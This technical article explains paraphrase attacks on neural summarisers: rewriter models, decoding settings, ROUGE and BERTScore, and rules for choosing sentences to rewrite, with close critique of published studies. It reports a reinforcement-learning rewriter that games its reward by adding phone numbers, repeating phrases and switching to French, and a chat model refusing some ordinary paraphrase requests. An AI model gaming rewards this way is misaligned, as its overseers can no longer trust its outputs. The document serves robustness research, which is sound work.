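# Paraphrase attacks on text summarisers: how neural rewriters are used to test whether wording alone changes a summary

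## What a paraphrase attack on a summariser is

A paraphrase attack on a text summariser rewords some of a document's sentences without changing their meaning, to try to make the summariser produce a different or worse summary. A separate model, the rewriter, produces the paraphrases, and the model under test is the target summariser (some papers call it the "victim model"). Researchers run these attacks mostly to find out how far a summary depends on a document's phrasing rather than its content.

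Thota and Nilizadeh (2024), in *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions*, give a typical example, rewording "Anissa Weier is brought into court for a hearing last month" as "Last month, Anissa Weier was taken to court for a hearing." They also try a word-substitution attack, which swaps single words for synonyms and keeps the sentence structure. This can produce nonsense, as when the same sentence puts Weier in court for "a listening". Word swaps also barely change syntax, so Askari, Chhabra and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing LLMs for Zero-shot Abstractive Summarization Through the Lens of Relevance Paraphrasing*, rewrite whole sentences instead.

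### Summarisers and the models behind them

An extractive summariser copies fragments, often whole sentences, from the document. An abstractive summariser writes new sentences and may use words that are not in the source. Paraphrase attacks target abstractive models, which are more informative to test. Paraphrasing a document would change an extractive summary even if the model picked the same sentences, because the summary copies their wording.

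Most of the older abstractive summarisers in this literature are encoder-decoder models. The encoder turns each token of the document (a word or a piece of one) into a vector that reflects the words around it. The decoder then writes the summary one token at a time, using the encoder's vectors and the tokens it has already written. A change in wording might therefore change the summary. A synonym shifts the vectors, which alters the probabilities of the next token, and once one token of the summary differs, the decoder chooses later tokens using different preceding text.

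Three encoder-decoder models come up again and again:

- **T5.** Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, treat every language task as text in, text out, with a short prefix on the input to name the task. In pre-training, T5 learns to fill in random stretches of missing text.
- **BART.** Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *BART*, corrupt a document by masking stretches of text and shuffling its sentences, and train the model to reconstruct the original.
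- **PEGASUS.** Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *PEGASUS*, designed their training for summarisation in particular. They remove whole sentences from a document, choosing those that share most words with the rest, and the model has to write the missing sentences from what remains.

T5 and PEGASUS appear in this literature both as rewriters and as target summarisers, so a model's name alone doesn't show which role it had in a study. Any text-to-text model can do either job if it is fine-tuned on the right examples. Li and Liu (2023), in *Summarization Attack via Paraphrasing (Student Abstract)*, use PEGASUS as the target summariser, and Thota and Nilizadeh attack all three models. Askari and colleagues tried versions of PEGASUS and T5 as rewriters before settling on the chat model Llama-2, and in a separate experiment they used PEGASUS as a target.

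### ROUGE and BERTScore

Researchers usually score a summary by comparing it with a reference summary, which a human wrote. The standard score is ROUGE, which measures word overlap. Let $c_s(g)$ be the number of times that $g$, a run of $n$ adjacent words, occurs in the model's summary $s$, and $c_r(g)$ the number of times it occurs in the reference $r$. Then recall, precision and their combination F1 are

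$$R_n=\frac{\sum_g \min(c_r(g),c_s(g))}{\sum_g c_r(g)},\qquad P_n=\frac{\sum_g \min(c_r(g),c_s(g))}{\sum_g c_s(g)},\qquad F_n=\frac{2P_nR_n}{P_n+R_n}.$$

ROUGE-1 counts single words ($n=1$), and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them. Papers usually report F1, often multiplied by 100.

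ROUGE's weakness here is that it doesn't count synonyms as matches. In *BERTScore*, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) compare two candidates with the reference "people like foreign cars". "Consumers prefer imported cars" means nearly the same thing, but its ROUGE-1 is only 0.25 because it shares just one word with the reference. "People like visiting places abroad" scores 0.44, even though it is about something else.

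Their remedy, BERTScore, compares vectors instead of spellings. A language model assigns each token a vector that depends on its context, scaled to length one, so that the product of two vectors measures their similarity. Each token then counts for as much as its best match in the other text:

$$R=\frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\mathbf{r}_i^{\top}\mathbf{s}_j,\qquad P=\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{j}\max_{i}\mathbf{r}_i^{\top}\mathbf{s}_j,\qquad F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

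Raw BERTScores fall in a narrow band because even unrelated sentences score fairly high. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues therefore offer a rescaled version, $(F-b)/(1-b)$, where $b$ is the average score of randomly paired sentences. Percentage drops from different papers can't be compared without knowing which version each paper used. If $b$ were 0.85, a drop from 0.90 to 0.88 would be about 2% on the raw scale and 40% on the rescaled one.

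*References Matter* (2025) surveyed recent conference papers on summarisation and found that 79% used ROUGE and 44% used BERTScore.

### The datasets

The documents and reference summaries come from a handful of public collections:

- **XSum:** about 227,000 BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary by a professional writer.
- **CNN/Daily Mail:** about 313,000 news articles, with the publishers' own bullet points as summaries.
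- **Multi-News:** about 56,000 sets of news articles on a common story, each with one human-written summary from the site newser.com.
- **Reddit TIFU:** about 120,000 informal personal stories, with the poster's own "TL;DR" line as the summary.

XSum and CNN/Daily Mail both contain news articles, but they require very different behaviour from a summariser. Lewis and colleagues report that copying the first three sentences of an article scores 40.4 on ROUGE-1 for CNN/Daily Mail, not far below BART's 44.2. On XSum, the same method scores 16.3, compared with 45.1 for BART.

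The dataset that Askari and colleagues call "News" is a collection that other researchers built for detecting fake news. Despite the similar name, it is not Multi-News.

### The attack as a constrained problem

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail. The idea comes from image recognition, where an attacker can change every pixel by too little to see and measure the total change with a standard formula. But in text, a reader can see every changed word, and there is no agreed formula for the distance between two sentences.

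Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, proposed that an adversarial example for a model that turns one text into another should preserve the meaning of the source but destroy the meaning of the output. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) adds that the altered text may also have to be grammatical, overlap with the original and arouse no suspicion in a human reader. In that paper's human evaluation of two leading synonym-swapping attacks, the altered texts often failed to preserve meaning and often aroused suspicion.

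For a summariser $S$ and a document $x$, the paraphrase attack becomes a search for a document $x'$:

$$\max_{x'}\; d\big(S(x),S(x')\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad m(x,x')\ge\tau\ \text{ and }\ f(x')\ge\varphi.$$

Here $d$ measures how much the summary changed, $m$ measures how well the new document preserves the meaning of the original, and $f$ measures how fluently the new document reads. The thresholds $\tau$ and $\varphi$ set how much loss of meaning and fluency the tester will accept. Most studies also cap the number of sentences that the rewriter may change.

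All the difficulty sits in $d$, $m$ and $f$, because every study has to pick its own. Michel and colleagues measure damage against a reference. Let $q$ be the similarity between the reference and the model's output for the original input, and $q'$ the similarity between the reference and its output for the altered input. The damage is the share of the score that the attack removes,

$$d_{tgt}=1-\frac{q'}{q},$$

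or zero if the score did not fall. They call an attack successful when $s_{src}+d_{tgt}>1$, where $s_{src}$ is the similarity between the original and altered inputs. In other words, the output must lose more than the input did.

Their own translation experiments show how much the result depends on the choice of score. On one French-to-English model, free word replacement cut the output score by 25.6% and left the inputs 74.3% similar, for a total just under the passing mark of 1. Swapping letters inside words did slightly less damage but left the inputs 86.6% similar, so it passed. Replacing words only with close neighbours in meaning failed, at about 0.93. But the similarity score, chrF, counts shared runs of characters, so a typo barely lowers it, while a thorough, faithful paraphrase would lower it a lot. Paraphrase attacks can use the same criterion, but they need a different similarity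 score.

The search is also awkward. *Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018) attacked summarisers by using the model's gradients to push the input's word vectors towards a bad output. When the vectors could move freely and were then rounded to the nearest real words, the attack failed on all 100 inputs tested. It worked when every step had to land on real words. But this method keeps the same number of words in the same positions, which a paraphrase does not, so paraphrase attacks let a rewriter propose whole sentences.

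Li and Liu's second reason for working with sentences is their claim that word swaps have little effect on summarisers. They don't measure this effect, and the claim looks too strong. *Precisely the Point* (2022) tested a simple word-swapping method on BART with 2,000 XSum articles, applying the criterion of Michel and colleagues, and ROUGE-L fell by 8.75%.

### No label to flip

An attack on a classifier has a clear test of success, such as whether rewording a review changes its label from positive to negative. A summariser has no label to change, as Thota and Nilizadeh point out, and its possible outputs are practically endless. If any change to the summary counted as success, the attack would be trivial. Cheng and colleagues don't use that definition because the changed word might be "the". They set harder goals: a summary that shares no words with the original summary, or one that contains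 a keyword the attacker chose.

The deeper problem is that one document has many good summaries. Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, asked people to summarise 100 news articles and mark the sentences they had relied on. Of the 16.6 sentences in an average article, at least one of the five annotators marked 5.4, but three or more agreed on only 0.6. When the annotators had to answer three set questions in their summaries, that last figure rose to 1.4, so much of the disagreement comes from the task not specifying what the reader wants to know.

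The resulting summaries differ just as much in wording. *References Matter* scored human summaries of the same document against one another and got average ROUGE-L scores of 25 to 29 out of 100 on three datasets, which are low enough to make competent people look like poor summarisers.

Michel and colleagues designed their criterion for translation, which has to convey everything in the source, so a translation with a different meaning is wrong. The analogy with summarisation is weaker because a summariser has to leave most things out. Its summaries of $x$ and $x'$ can report different facts, and so differ greatly in meaning, but both may still be accurate and useful. A fall in ROUGE against a single reference therefore does not show whether the summary is worse or only different.

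### Worst-case attack and robustness testing

The word "attack" covers two kinds of experiment. In a worst-case attack, the attacker tries a change to the text, looks at the target's summary, and keeps the changes that damage it. In a general robustness test, the rewriter uses no information about the target, and the tester compares the summaries from before and after the rewriting. Askari and colleagues state that theirs is the second kind.

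A successful attack proves that a harmful rewording exists, but it doesn't show how often ordinary rewording does harm. A robustness test instead estimates the typical effect of rewording. Even if that effect is small, a more thorough search could still find a rewording that does much more harm.

The two also demand different things of whoever runs them.

| Study | What guides the changes | What the attacker needs |
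|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues (word substitution) | The target's gradients | The target's parameters |
| Li and Liu | The change in ROUGE after deleting each sentence in turn | Repeated runs of the target, and a reference summary |
| Askari and colleagues | The similarity of each source sentence to the reference summary | A reference summary |
| Thota and Nilizadeh (paraphrase version) | Position: the opening sentences of the first document | Only the document |

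A paraphrase method that depends on a reference summary is a laboratory test, even if it is called an attack. Researchers working with XSum have a reference summary for every article, but an outsider trying to distort the summary of this morning's news would not have one.

The attack by Li and Liu uses the target's outputs to choose which sentences to rewrite, but the rewriter doesn't search for the most damaging wording. Another paraphrase of the same sentences could do more harm, so the attack is not fully worst-case.

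Thota and Nilizadeh describe the most realistic adversary, someone who plants fabricated stories in several news outlets and wants a fact-checking service's summaries to leave them out. This attacker cannot see the summariser's parameters or training data. The paraphrase version of the attack just rewords the opening sentences, on the assumption that summarisers rely heavily on them (lead bias). Because the rewording doesn't depend on the summariser's output, the method is a robustness test, though the paper presents it as an attack.

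## Choosing and running the rewriter

A rewriter has to change a sentence's wording a lot while keeping its meaning the same, and most settings that help with one hurt the other. If the wording barely changes, the rewrite doesn't really test the summariser. If the rewriter drops or alters a fact, the summary may change because the content did, and the tester will wrongly blame the summariser.

### Fine-tuning on sentence pairs

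T5 and PEGASUS don't paraphrase until someone fine-tunes them on pairs $(x, y)$, where $y$ is a rewording of $x$. The model reads $x$ and predicts $y$ one token at a time, and training adjusts its weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x).$$

The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to each token of the paraphrase it was shown. The loss does not measure factual accuracy, so the model learns to keep dates and names only as far as the training pairs keep them. If the paraphrases in those pairs are often shorter than the originals, the model also learns to shorten.

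Training pairs come from several sources, including question-and-answer sites, where many people ask the same thing in different words. *Hierarchical Sketch Induction for Paraphrase Generation* (Hosking, Tang and Lapata, 2022) uses two such collections, from WikiAnswers and Quora, along with image captions that several people wrote for the same photograph. These human-written pairs are plentiful, but questions and captions don't look much like news sentences. Two people describing a photo also pick different details, so a model trained on captions learns to treat details as optional. Another source is bilingual text, where a translation model turns the foreign side into English to pair with the existing English side. The newest method is to have a chat model write the paraphrases.

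Many testers download a trained rewriter from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Askari and colleagues tried two of these. The PEGASUS one is Rajauria's *pegasus paraphrase*, and the file history in its Hugging Face repository, *pegasus_paraphrase*, goes back to September 2020. Rajauria doesn't name the training pairs, but the model's description page, called a model card, includes ten sample paraphrases of the sentence "The ultimate test of your knowledge is your capacity to convey it to another." Nine leave out "to another", and the first also leaves out "ultimate". These omissions could come from the training pairs or from PEGASUS's original training as a summariser, but nobody can tell which without the data.

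The T5 rewriter is Vorobev and Kuznetsov's *chatgpt paraphraser on T5 base* (2023). They had ChatGPT paraphrase Quora questions, passages from the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD 2.0 and CNN news text, then trained T5-base on the results for five passes. They list 196,465 batches of 64, or about 12.6 million pairs, but don't state whether this counts one pass or all five. Because its training data includes news, this rewriter is a better match for summarisation datasets than one trained only on questions.

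Its sample outputs still contain errors. The input is a sentence about the band Rammstein recording an album in the south of France in May and June 2000 and mixing it in Stockholm that October. One of the five paraphrases omits Stockholm and puts the mixing "between October and September". Another repeats the one next to it word for word and then adds a stray "It".

Hugging Face also hosts ParaphraseGPT, the same T5 rewriter trained further on PAWS, a Google dataset of sentence pairs that share most of their words but don't always mean the same thing. This training might help a rewriter preserve who did what, which is one of the things the T5 model gets wrong below.

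### Decoding settings

The trained model only produces probabilities for the next token. The decoding method uses these to build a sentence, and it strongly affects how far the paraphrase departs from the original wording.

Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial sentences, extends each by one token, and retains those with the highest total probability. It favours conventional wordings, and its candidates tend to differ by only a word or two. Diverse beam search splits the beams into groups and penalises a group for choosing a token that an earlier group chose at the same position.

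Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. A temperature $T$ controls how random the draw is. If $z_i$ is the model's raw score for token $i$, then

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

A temperature below 1 concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, while one above 1 spreads it out, which produces more variety and more mistakes. Nucleus sampling reduces these mistakes by drawing only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total, such as 0.95.

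Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, provide a useful measurement of how much this choice matters. They took a ready-made T5 paraphraser, generated 48 paraphrases of each test sentence, and counted an attack as successful if any of the 48 changed a sentiment classifier's answer while passing a set of automatic checks on meaning and grammar. With the same model and only the decoding changed, the success rates were:

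| Decoding method | Film reviews | Financial news |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 14.5% | 11.3% |
| Diverse beam search, 6 groups | 20.6% | 13.2% |
| Diverse beam search, 48 groups | 24.5% | 21.4% |
| Nucleus sampling | 30.6% | 20.8% |

Decoding settings can double the result, so a study that names its rewriter but omits these settings is incomplete. Settings that increase variety can also make the output less fluent. In the versions of the model that Roth and colleagues had trained further, the outputs with 48 groups were consistently the least fluent.

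The example code on both model cards sets a temperature that has no effect. Rajauria's code uses ten beams and a temperature of 1.5, while Vorobev and Kuznetsov's uses five beams in five groups and a temperature of 0.7. Hugging Face's software applies the temperature only when sampling is switched on, and neither example switches it on. A tester who raises the temperature in either example to get more variety will therefore see no change.

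The diversity penalty of 3.0 does matter in the T5 example. The software subtracts it from a token's log-probability once for each earlier group that chose that token at the same position. Since $e^{3}\approx 20$, a token that one earlier group has used must be about 20 times as probable as an unpenalised rival to be chosen again. This pushes the rewriter strongly away from the obvious wording, which is sometimes the wording that states the fact correctly.

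Two other settings are risky for news. Rajauria's code cuts both input and output at 60 tokens, so the end of a long sentence never reaches the model, and no error message appears. The T5 code forbids any pair of adjacent tokens from appearing twice. This prevents loops, but if a sentence names the University of Denver twice, the paraphrase can't keep both mentions in full.

### Three rewriters on the same sentences

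Askari and colleagues paraphrased ten sentences with each of the two downloaded models and with Llama-2-13B, which they simply prompted. They then scored each paraphrase against its original sentence:

| Rewriter | BERTScore | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS | 94.29 | 80.17 |
| T5 | 93.92 | 72.20 |
| Llama-2-13B | 92.16 | 60.64 |

PEGASUS scores highest on both measures, but Askari and colleagues chose Llama-2 because they thought its paraphrases read much better. The two sentences they print support that choice.

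The first sentence is about a man named Zarif and contains four dated facts. Here is what each rewriter did with them:

| Fact in the original | PEGASUS | T5 | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the country in 1977 | Contradicts it | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Undergraduate degree, San Francisco State, 1981 | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Master's degree, Denver, 1984 | Keeps it | Loses the date | Keeps it |
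| Doctorate, Denver, 1988 | Loses it | Keeps it | Keeps it |

Askari and colleagues mention only that PEGASUS omitted the departure in 1977. The output also has Zarif earning his degrees "while he was still in the country", the opposite of what the original implies, and leaves out his doctorate.

In the second sentence, a spry 91-year-old called Barker hosts the first game of a television show and then hands over to Carey. PEGASUS drops the description of Barker. T5 garbles it and applies it to Carey, who finishes the show "looking sappy at 91". Llama-2 keeps the age with Barker but changes "spry" to "youthful", drops "classic" from the description of the game, and has Carey conclude a "segment".

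ROUGE-1 gives a paraphraser a higher score for copying more of the original, which is the opposite of what a paraphraser should do. The original Barker sentence has 28 words, counting "price-guessing" as two. PEGASUS's version has 23, of which 22 also occur in the original, so its F1 is $2\times22/(28+23)=0.86$. T5's version scores 0.77 and Llama-2's 0.64. PEGASUS loses a little recall for the missing phrase but gains far more by copying the rest.

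BERTScore gave the same ranking, though the first and last rewriters were only 2.1 points apart on ten sentences. When Askari and colleagues scored Llama-2's paraphrases over their full datasets, the average ranged from 91.9 on Reddit to 94.1 on XSum, so the score varied as much between datasets as between rewriters.

The comparison also must have run T5 with settings other than those on its model card, which forbid repeated token pairs, because T5's Zarif sentence contains "from the University of Denver" twice. Askari and colleagues don't list the settings they used. Ten sentences with unknown decoding settings can't establish which rewriter is best, but they are enough to show that a tester shouldn't pick one by its similarity score.

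### Back-translation

Back-translation needs no paraphrase pairs. One translation model turns the English sentence into another language, and a second translates the result back. The second model works only from the translation, so it can't copy the original wording. Translation models have also had far more training data than any paraphraser, and their training strongly favours keeping all of the source's content.

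The user has little control over how much the rewriter changes. A simple sentence may come back word for word, while an ambiguous one has two chances to be misinterpreted.

Li and Liu compared their attack with back-translation through German. On their word-vector measure, the back-translated sentences stayed slightly closer to the originals than the paraphrased ones did, whichever method they used to select sentences. Back-translation also damaged the summaries less. In *Adversarial Machine Learning in Generative Models*, a doctoral thesis that extends the work, Li (2025) identifies the translator as T5. The original T5 learned to translate from English into German but not back, so the return step needs further training or a different model, and Li describes neither.

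### The paraphraser built on sketches

Li and Liu do not name or cite the main rewriter in their attack. They write only that it uses "hierarchical sketches" to vary vocabulary and grammar, and Li's thesis repeats this description. The description closely matches the model of Hosking and colleagues, which is probably the one they used.

That model separates what a sentence means from how it is built. One vector holds the meaning. A second vector, for syntax, is a sum of entries from $D$ codebooks, which are lists of learned vectors:

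$$\mathbf{z}_{syn}=\sum_{d=1}^{D}\mathbf{C}_d(q_d).$$

The first code, $q_1$, selects the entry nearest to the sentence's syntax vector. Each later code selects the entry nearest to what the previous codes left over, so early codes fix the broad structure and later codes fill in the detail. Hosking and colleagues use three levels with 16 entries each, which allows 4,096 possible sketches.

In training, the model has to produce a target sentence from two others, one with the same meaning and one with a similar structure. This pushes it to take the content from the first and the form from the second. When it paraphrases a new sentence, a small network predicts suitable codes for the form from the meaning alone, so the user doesn't have to supply a template.

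The separation isn't perfect. Given "Two types of fats in body?", some codes produce questions about what the types are, and others produce questions about how many there are. The caption model rewrites a caption about toy animals in front of a red wooden wagon as one about stuffed animals next to a wooden cart. The new caption is acceptable for the same photo, but in a news story the changes would be three small errors.

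Hosking and colleagues also ran into the copying problem. BLEU, a score of overlapping word sequences, gave 34.5 to unedited Quora questions when they compared these with the human paraphrases, against 33.1 for their model. They therefore rely on a version that subtracts credit for resembling the input:

$$\text{iBLEU}=0.8\,\text{BLEU}(\text{output},\text{reference})-0.2\,\text{BLEU}(\text{output},\text{input}).$$

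Their model scores 18.4 on this measure, and copying scores 7.6. Their human evaluation of 300 sentences showed the same trade-off between variety and fidelity. Of the four models tested, an older and simpler one preserved meaning best but changed the wording least.

If Li and Liu used this model as published, they paraphrased BBC news with a model trained on questions and captions. Some of the damage to the summaries could then come from bad paraphrases.

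### Prompted language models

The easiest rewriter to set up today is a chat model prompted to paraphrase. Askari and colleagues told Llama-2 that it was an expert in paraphrasing, gave it one sentence at a time and asked it to return only the paraphrase. They did not explicitly ask the model to preserve facts.

*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) uses a more careful prompt to create faithful rewordings of a source passage. The prompt requires the model to change the sentence structure but "retain all factual detail (names, dates, numbers, etc.)". It also includes a request for a new tone, which a paraphrase attack should leave out because a summariser might react to the tone.

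Small changes to the paraphrasing prompt may not much affect how far the wording moves from the original. *PTEB* (2025), a test of how well text-embedding models handle paraphrases, compared four versions of a prompt. The average edit distance between original and paraphrase, which measures how many changes are needed to turn one into the other, stayed between 0.81 and 0.84. But each prompt was run only once, and edit distance doesn't show whether a paraphrase has lost a fact.

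Llama-2 also made factual errors, in examples that Askari and colleagues print without comment. One paraphrase drops a student's confession by changing "admitted to placing the noose" on a tree to say that police discovered the student had done it. Another changes a dirt-covered dog to a "badly injured" one. In a third, a Reddit user who is 18 now and describing something from five years ago becomes someone who was 18 at the time. Askari and colleagues picked the Reddit examples for their low similarity scores, so those examples overstate the problem, but the student and the dog come from the ordinary CNN examples.

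Llama-2 dates from 2023, and a tester starting now would use a much stronger model. It is also better to use a rewriter that isn't the model being tested, because a model's own phrasing may be unusually easy for it to summarise. Askari and colleagues used Llama-2 both to rewrite the articles and as one of the four chat models whose summaries they tested.

### Training a rewriter to do damage

All of these rewriters paraphrase without regard to the target model. Roth and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to train a rewriter against a particular classifier. In reinforcement learning, the model receives a numerical reward for each output and becomes more likely to produce outputs that receive higher rewards.

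They start from the ready-made T5 paraphraser. For a sentence $x$ with correct label $y$, let $f(x)_y$ be the classifier's confidence in that label. The damage done by a paraphrase $x'$ is $V=f(x)_y-f(x')_y$, and the reward is

$$r(x,x')=\max\big(0,\ \min(10,\ 35\,\delta(x,x')\,V)\big).$$

The factor $\delta$ enforces the constraints. It is 1 if the paraphrase passes every check and 0 if it fails any of them, so a devastating paraphrase that changes the meaning should earn nothing. A valid one that lowers the confidence by 0.1 earns 3.5, and the reward reaches its ceiling at a fall of about 0.29. To pass, a paraphrase must meet five conditions:

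- A language-inference model gives less than a 0.2 probability that it contradicts the original.
- The cosine similarity between the two sentences' vectors is at least 0.8.
- A grammar model gives at least a 0.5 probability that it is an acceptable sentence.
- Its length is within 30 characters of the original's.
- It doesn't add a contrast word such as "however" or "nonetheless" at the start or end.

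At each training step the rewriter samples a paraphrase, and the method adjusts the weights to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}=-\big[r(x,x')-b(x)-\beta D_{KL}\big]\log\pi(x'\mid x).$$

Here $\pi(x'\mid x)$ is the probability that the rewriter gives to the paraphrase. The baseline $b(x)$ is the average reward for recent paraphrases of the same sentence, so a paraphrase becomes more likely only if its reward exceeds that average. $D_{KL}$ measures how far the rewriter has moved from the original paraphraser, and $\beta$, set to 0.4, controls how strongly that movement is penalised.

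With beam search, the success rate rose from 14.5% to 85.5% on film reviews and from 11.3% to 88.1% on financial news. These figures are from the results table, which shows the best of three runs. The accompanying text gives 61.9% and 82.0% without explaining the difference. A word-substitution attack that queried the classifier about as often succeeded on 67.7% of the film reviews. This comparison excludes the queries used to train the rewriter, which sampled a paraphrase of each of 2,972 reviews in every pass, for up to 100 passes.

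The more serious problem is that the results may not be paraphrases. Three of the researchers, without knowing which method had produced each example, judged whether the successful attacks on 41 financial sentences kept the original sentiment. Only 59% did, compared with all of those from the untrained paraphraser. In one published example, net sales fell "from EUR 59" million, when the original figure was 59.9. The decimal doesn't matter for classifying sentiment, but a summary might well include it.

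Roth and colleagues also describe tricks the rewriter tried in training, such as adding phone numbers, repeating phrases and switching a few words into French. They added the last two conditions on the list after seeing what the rewriter did without them.

*Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (2024) follows a similar plan. Its rewriter is FLAN-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, and its targets are again classifiers. Nobody appears to have published a rewriter trained this way against a summariser. The nearest equivalent, SummAttacker, from *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Systems with Dual Augmentation* (2023), searches for harmful word swaps one at a time and does not train a rewriter.

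The method could be applied to summarisers if $V$ became the fall in a summary's score, but it would be slower and noisier. Computing each reward would require generating a whole summary, and rewording one sentence in thirty will often have little effect. Since a lower score doesn't always mean a worse summary, the rewriter could also learn to lower the score without making the summary worse.

### Near-copies, refusals and lost referents

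Paraphrases that barely change the original wording make a summariser look more robust than it is. To avoid this, researchers can generate several paraphrases of each text, discard those that fail a check on meaning, and choose the remaining one whose wording overlaps least with the original. Choosing by overlap alone works less well because it tends to select paraphrases with mistakes. Reporting the average overlap also lets readers see how hard the test was.

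Prompted models sometimes refuse to paraphrase. Llama-2 declined 4.93% of the sentences that Askari and colleagues gave it, because of objectionable language or content, and they removed every affected article from both the original and the rewritten sets. This keeps the comparison fair but underrepresents stories about violence and crime, which are a good part of the news. It can also remove more than 5% of the articles, because each CNN/Daily Mail article has up to about four sentences to rewrite. If refusals fell at random, around 17% of articles would contain at least one, but they probably cluster in the same articles, so the true figure should be lower.

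Refusal rates vary widely with the model and the material. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), the rewriter refused to rewrite 31 of 53,966 benchmark questions, or about 0.06% (the paper gives a far smaller percentage because of an arithmetic error). Whatever the rate, the tester has to detect refusals automatically, or the refusal message will end up in the middle of the article.

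Pronouns cause trouble because most rewriters process one sentence at a time. In a Reddit post, the narrator asks "him" for a raise, and in Llama-2's version "my boss" looks up from the desk. The substitution is sensible, but it adds information that the sentence didn't contain. On the T5 rewriter's model card, two of the five paraphrases wrongly refer to a record by the band Rammstein as "his album".

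A rewrite can also damage the sentence that follows it. If a rewriter reverses the order of two names, a "he" in the next sentence may seem to refer to the other person, and comparing single sentences will not catch this. With a chat model, the tester can supply the whole paragraph and ask for a new version of one marked sentence. The T5 and PEGASUS rewriters cannot do this, so someone has to read the rewritten sentences in context.

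## Choosing which sentences to rewrite

Every sentence that goes through the rewriter is another chance for an error. Testers therefore rewrite only a few sentences per document, and they need a rule for picking them. Four rules are described here, and their costs differ enormously. These figures are for an average XSum article, which has 19 sentences:

| Rule | What it uses | Calls to the target to choose the edits | Sentences rewritten |
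|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out ranking | Reference summary and the target's outputs | 20 | About 4 |
| Relevance paraphrasing | Reference summary | 0 | 1 |
| Opening sentences | Position in the document | 0 | 2 or 3 |
| Greedy search, 15 paraphrases per sentence | The target's outputs and a score to push down | About 1,050 | Up to 4 |

### Leave-one-out ranking

Li and Liu rank sentences by how much the summary suffers without them. Let $x$ be the document, $x_{-i}$ the document without sentence $i$, $S$ the target summariser and $r$ the reference summary. The importance of sentence $i$ is

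$$g_i=\text{ROUGE}(S(x),r)-\text{ROUGE}(S(x_{-i}),r).$$

The procedure has four steps:

1. Summarise the full document and score the summary.
2. Delete each sentence in turn, summarise what remains and compute $g_i$.
3. Sort the sentences from the highest $g_i$ to the lowest.
4. Paraphrase the top 20%, up to a maximum of five sentences.

A 19-sentence article needs 20 summaries, one of the full text and one of each of the 19 shortened versions. For 1,000 XSum articles of that length, that means about 20,000 summaries before any rewriting starts. The rewriter then changes 20% of the sentences, or about four per article. An average CNN/Daily Mail article has 33 sentences and needs 34 summaries. Twenty per cent would be nearly seven sentences, so the limit of five applies.

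Li chose 20% after trying values from 5% to 30% and finding that the damage levelled off above 20%. The five-sentence limit may partly explain this. Five sentences are only 15% of an average CNN/Daily Mail article, so if the limit applied during the test, raising the percentage further would have changed nothing in most articles. Li doesn't say whether the limit applied.

Deleting a sentence shows how much the summary depends on the sentence's content, not its wording. A summary might change greatly when a sentence is deleted but stay the same however that sentence is paraphrased. A tester could instead replace each sentence with a paraphrase in step 2, which measures the effect of wording and takes the same number of calls.

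A random control is also useful, because it shows whether the ranking beats chance. Li and Liu compare their ranking with two that score sentences by their words, but not with a random choice. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) included a random order in its tests of word-substitution attacks on classifiers. Against a BERT model that judged Yelp reviews, attacks that ranked words by deletion succeeded on 91.9% of reviews with one source of synonyms, compared with 72.3% for random order. With another source, the figures were 54.3% and 53.9%, and the ranked attack used twice as many calls. Sentences may behave differently from words, but a random control takes little extra work.

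### Errors in the printed algorithm

Anyone who implements Li and Liu's method from the paper alone will run into trouble, because the text, the equation and the pseudo-code disagree.

The equation subtracts the original score from the score after deletion, so an important sentence gets a negative value. The pseudo-code subtracts the other way round. Li's thesis repeats the equation but says that a higher value means a more critical sentence, which is backwards. A tester who followed the thesis would rewrite the sentences whose deletion improves the score. The usual convention, as in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026), is to subtract the shortened document's score from the full document's.

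The pseudo-code adds the scores to a list in document order and takes the first few entries without sorting them, so it would always pick the opening sentences.

According to the text, the attack replaces the top $k$ sentences, which for an XSum article means one document with four changes. The pseudo-code instead replaces one sentence at a time, starting from the original document each time, so it produces four documents with one change each. The version in the thesis saves all of these single-change documents.

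The pseudo-code limits the number of rewritten sentences to 20% of the average article length across the dataset, not 20% of the individual article. A six-sentence XSum article would therefore have about four sentences rewritten, or two-thirds of its text.

The published results suggest that the program Li and Liu ran didn't have the first two errors. Without a sort, all three ranking methods would have picked the same sentences, but their results differ. With the wrong sign, deleting the top-ranked sentences should have raised ROUGE, but it fell by 17.8 points. The evidence on the third problem is less clear, although the damage in Li's thesis grows with $k$, as it would if the program replaced the sentences together.

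Even a corrected version never tries a paraphrase on the target before accepting it, so a harmless paraphrase of an important sentence stays in.

### Relevance paraphrasing

Askari and colleagues skip the target altogether when they choose sentences. For each sentence of the reference summary, they find the most similar sentence in the article and rewrite that one. They measure similarity with TF-IDF, which gives a word more weight if it is frequent in a sentence and rare elsewhere. In its basic form, the weight of word $w$ in sentence $s$ is

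$$v_w(s)=\text{tf}(w,s)\,\log\frac{N}{\text{df}(w)},$$

where $\text{tf}$ counts the word's occurrences in the sentence, $N$ is the number of sentences in the collection, and $\text{df}$ is the number of them that contain the word. Each sentence becomes a vector of these weights, and the rule picks the article sentence whose vector is closest to that of the reference sentence.

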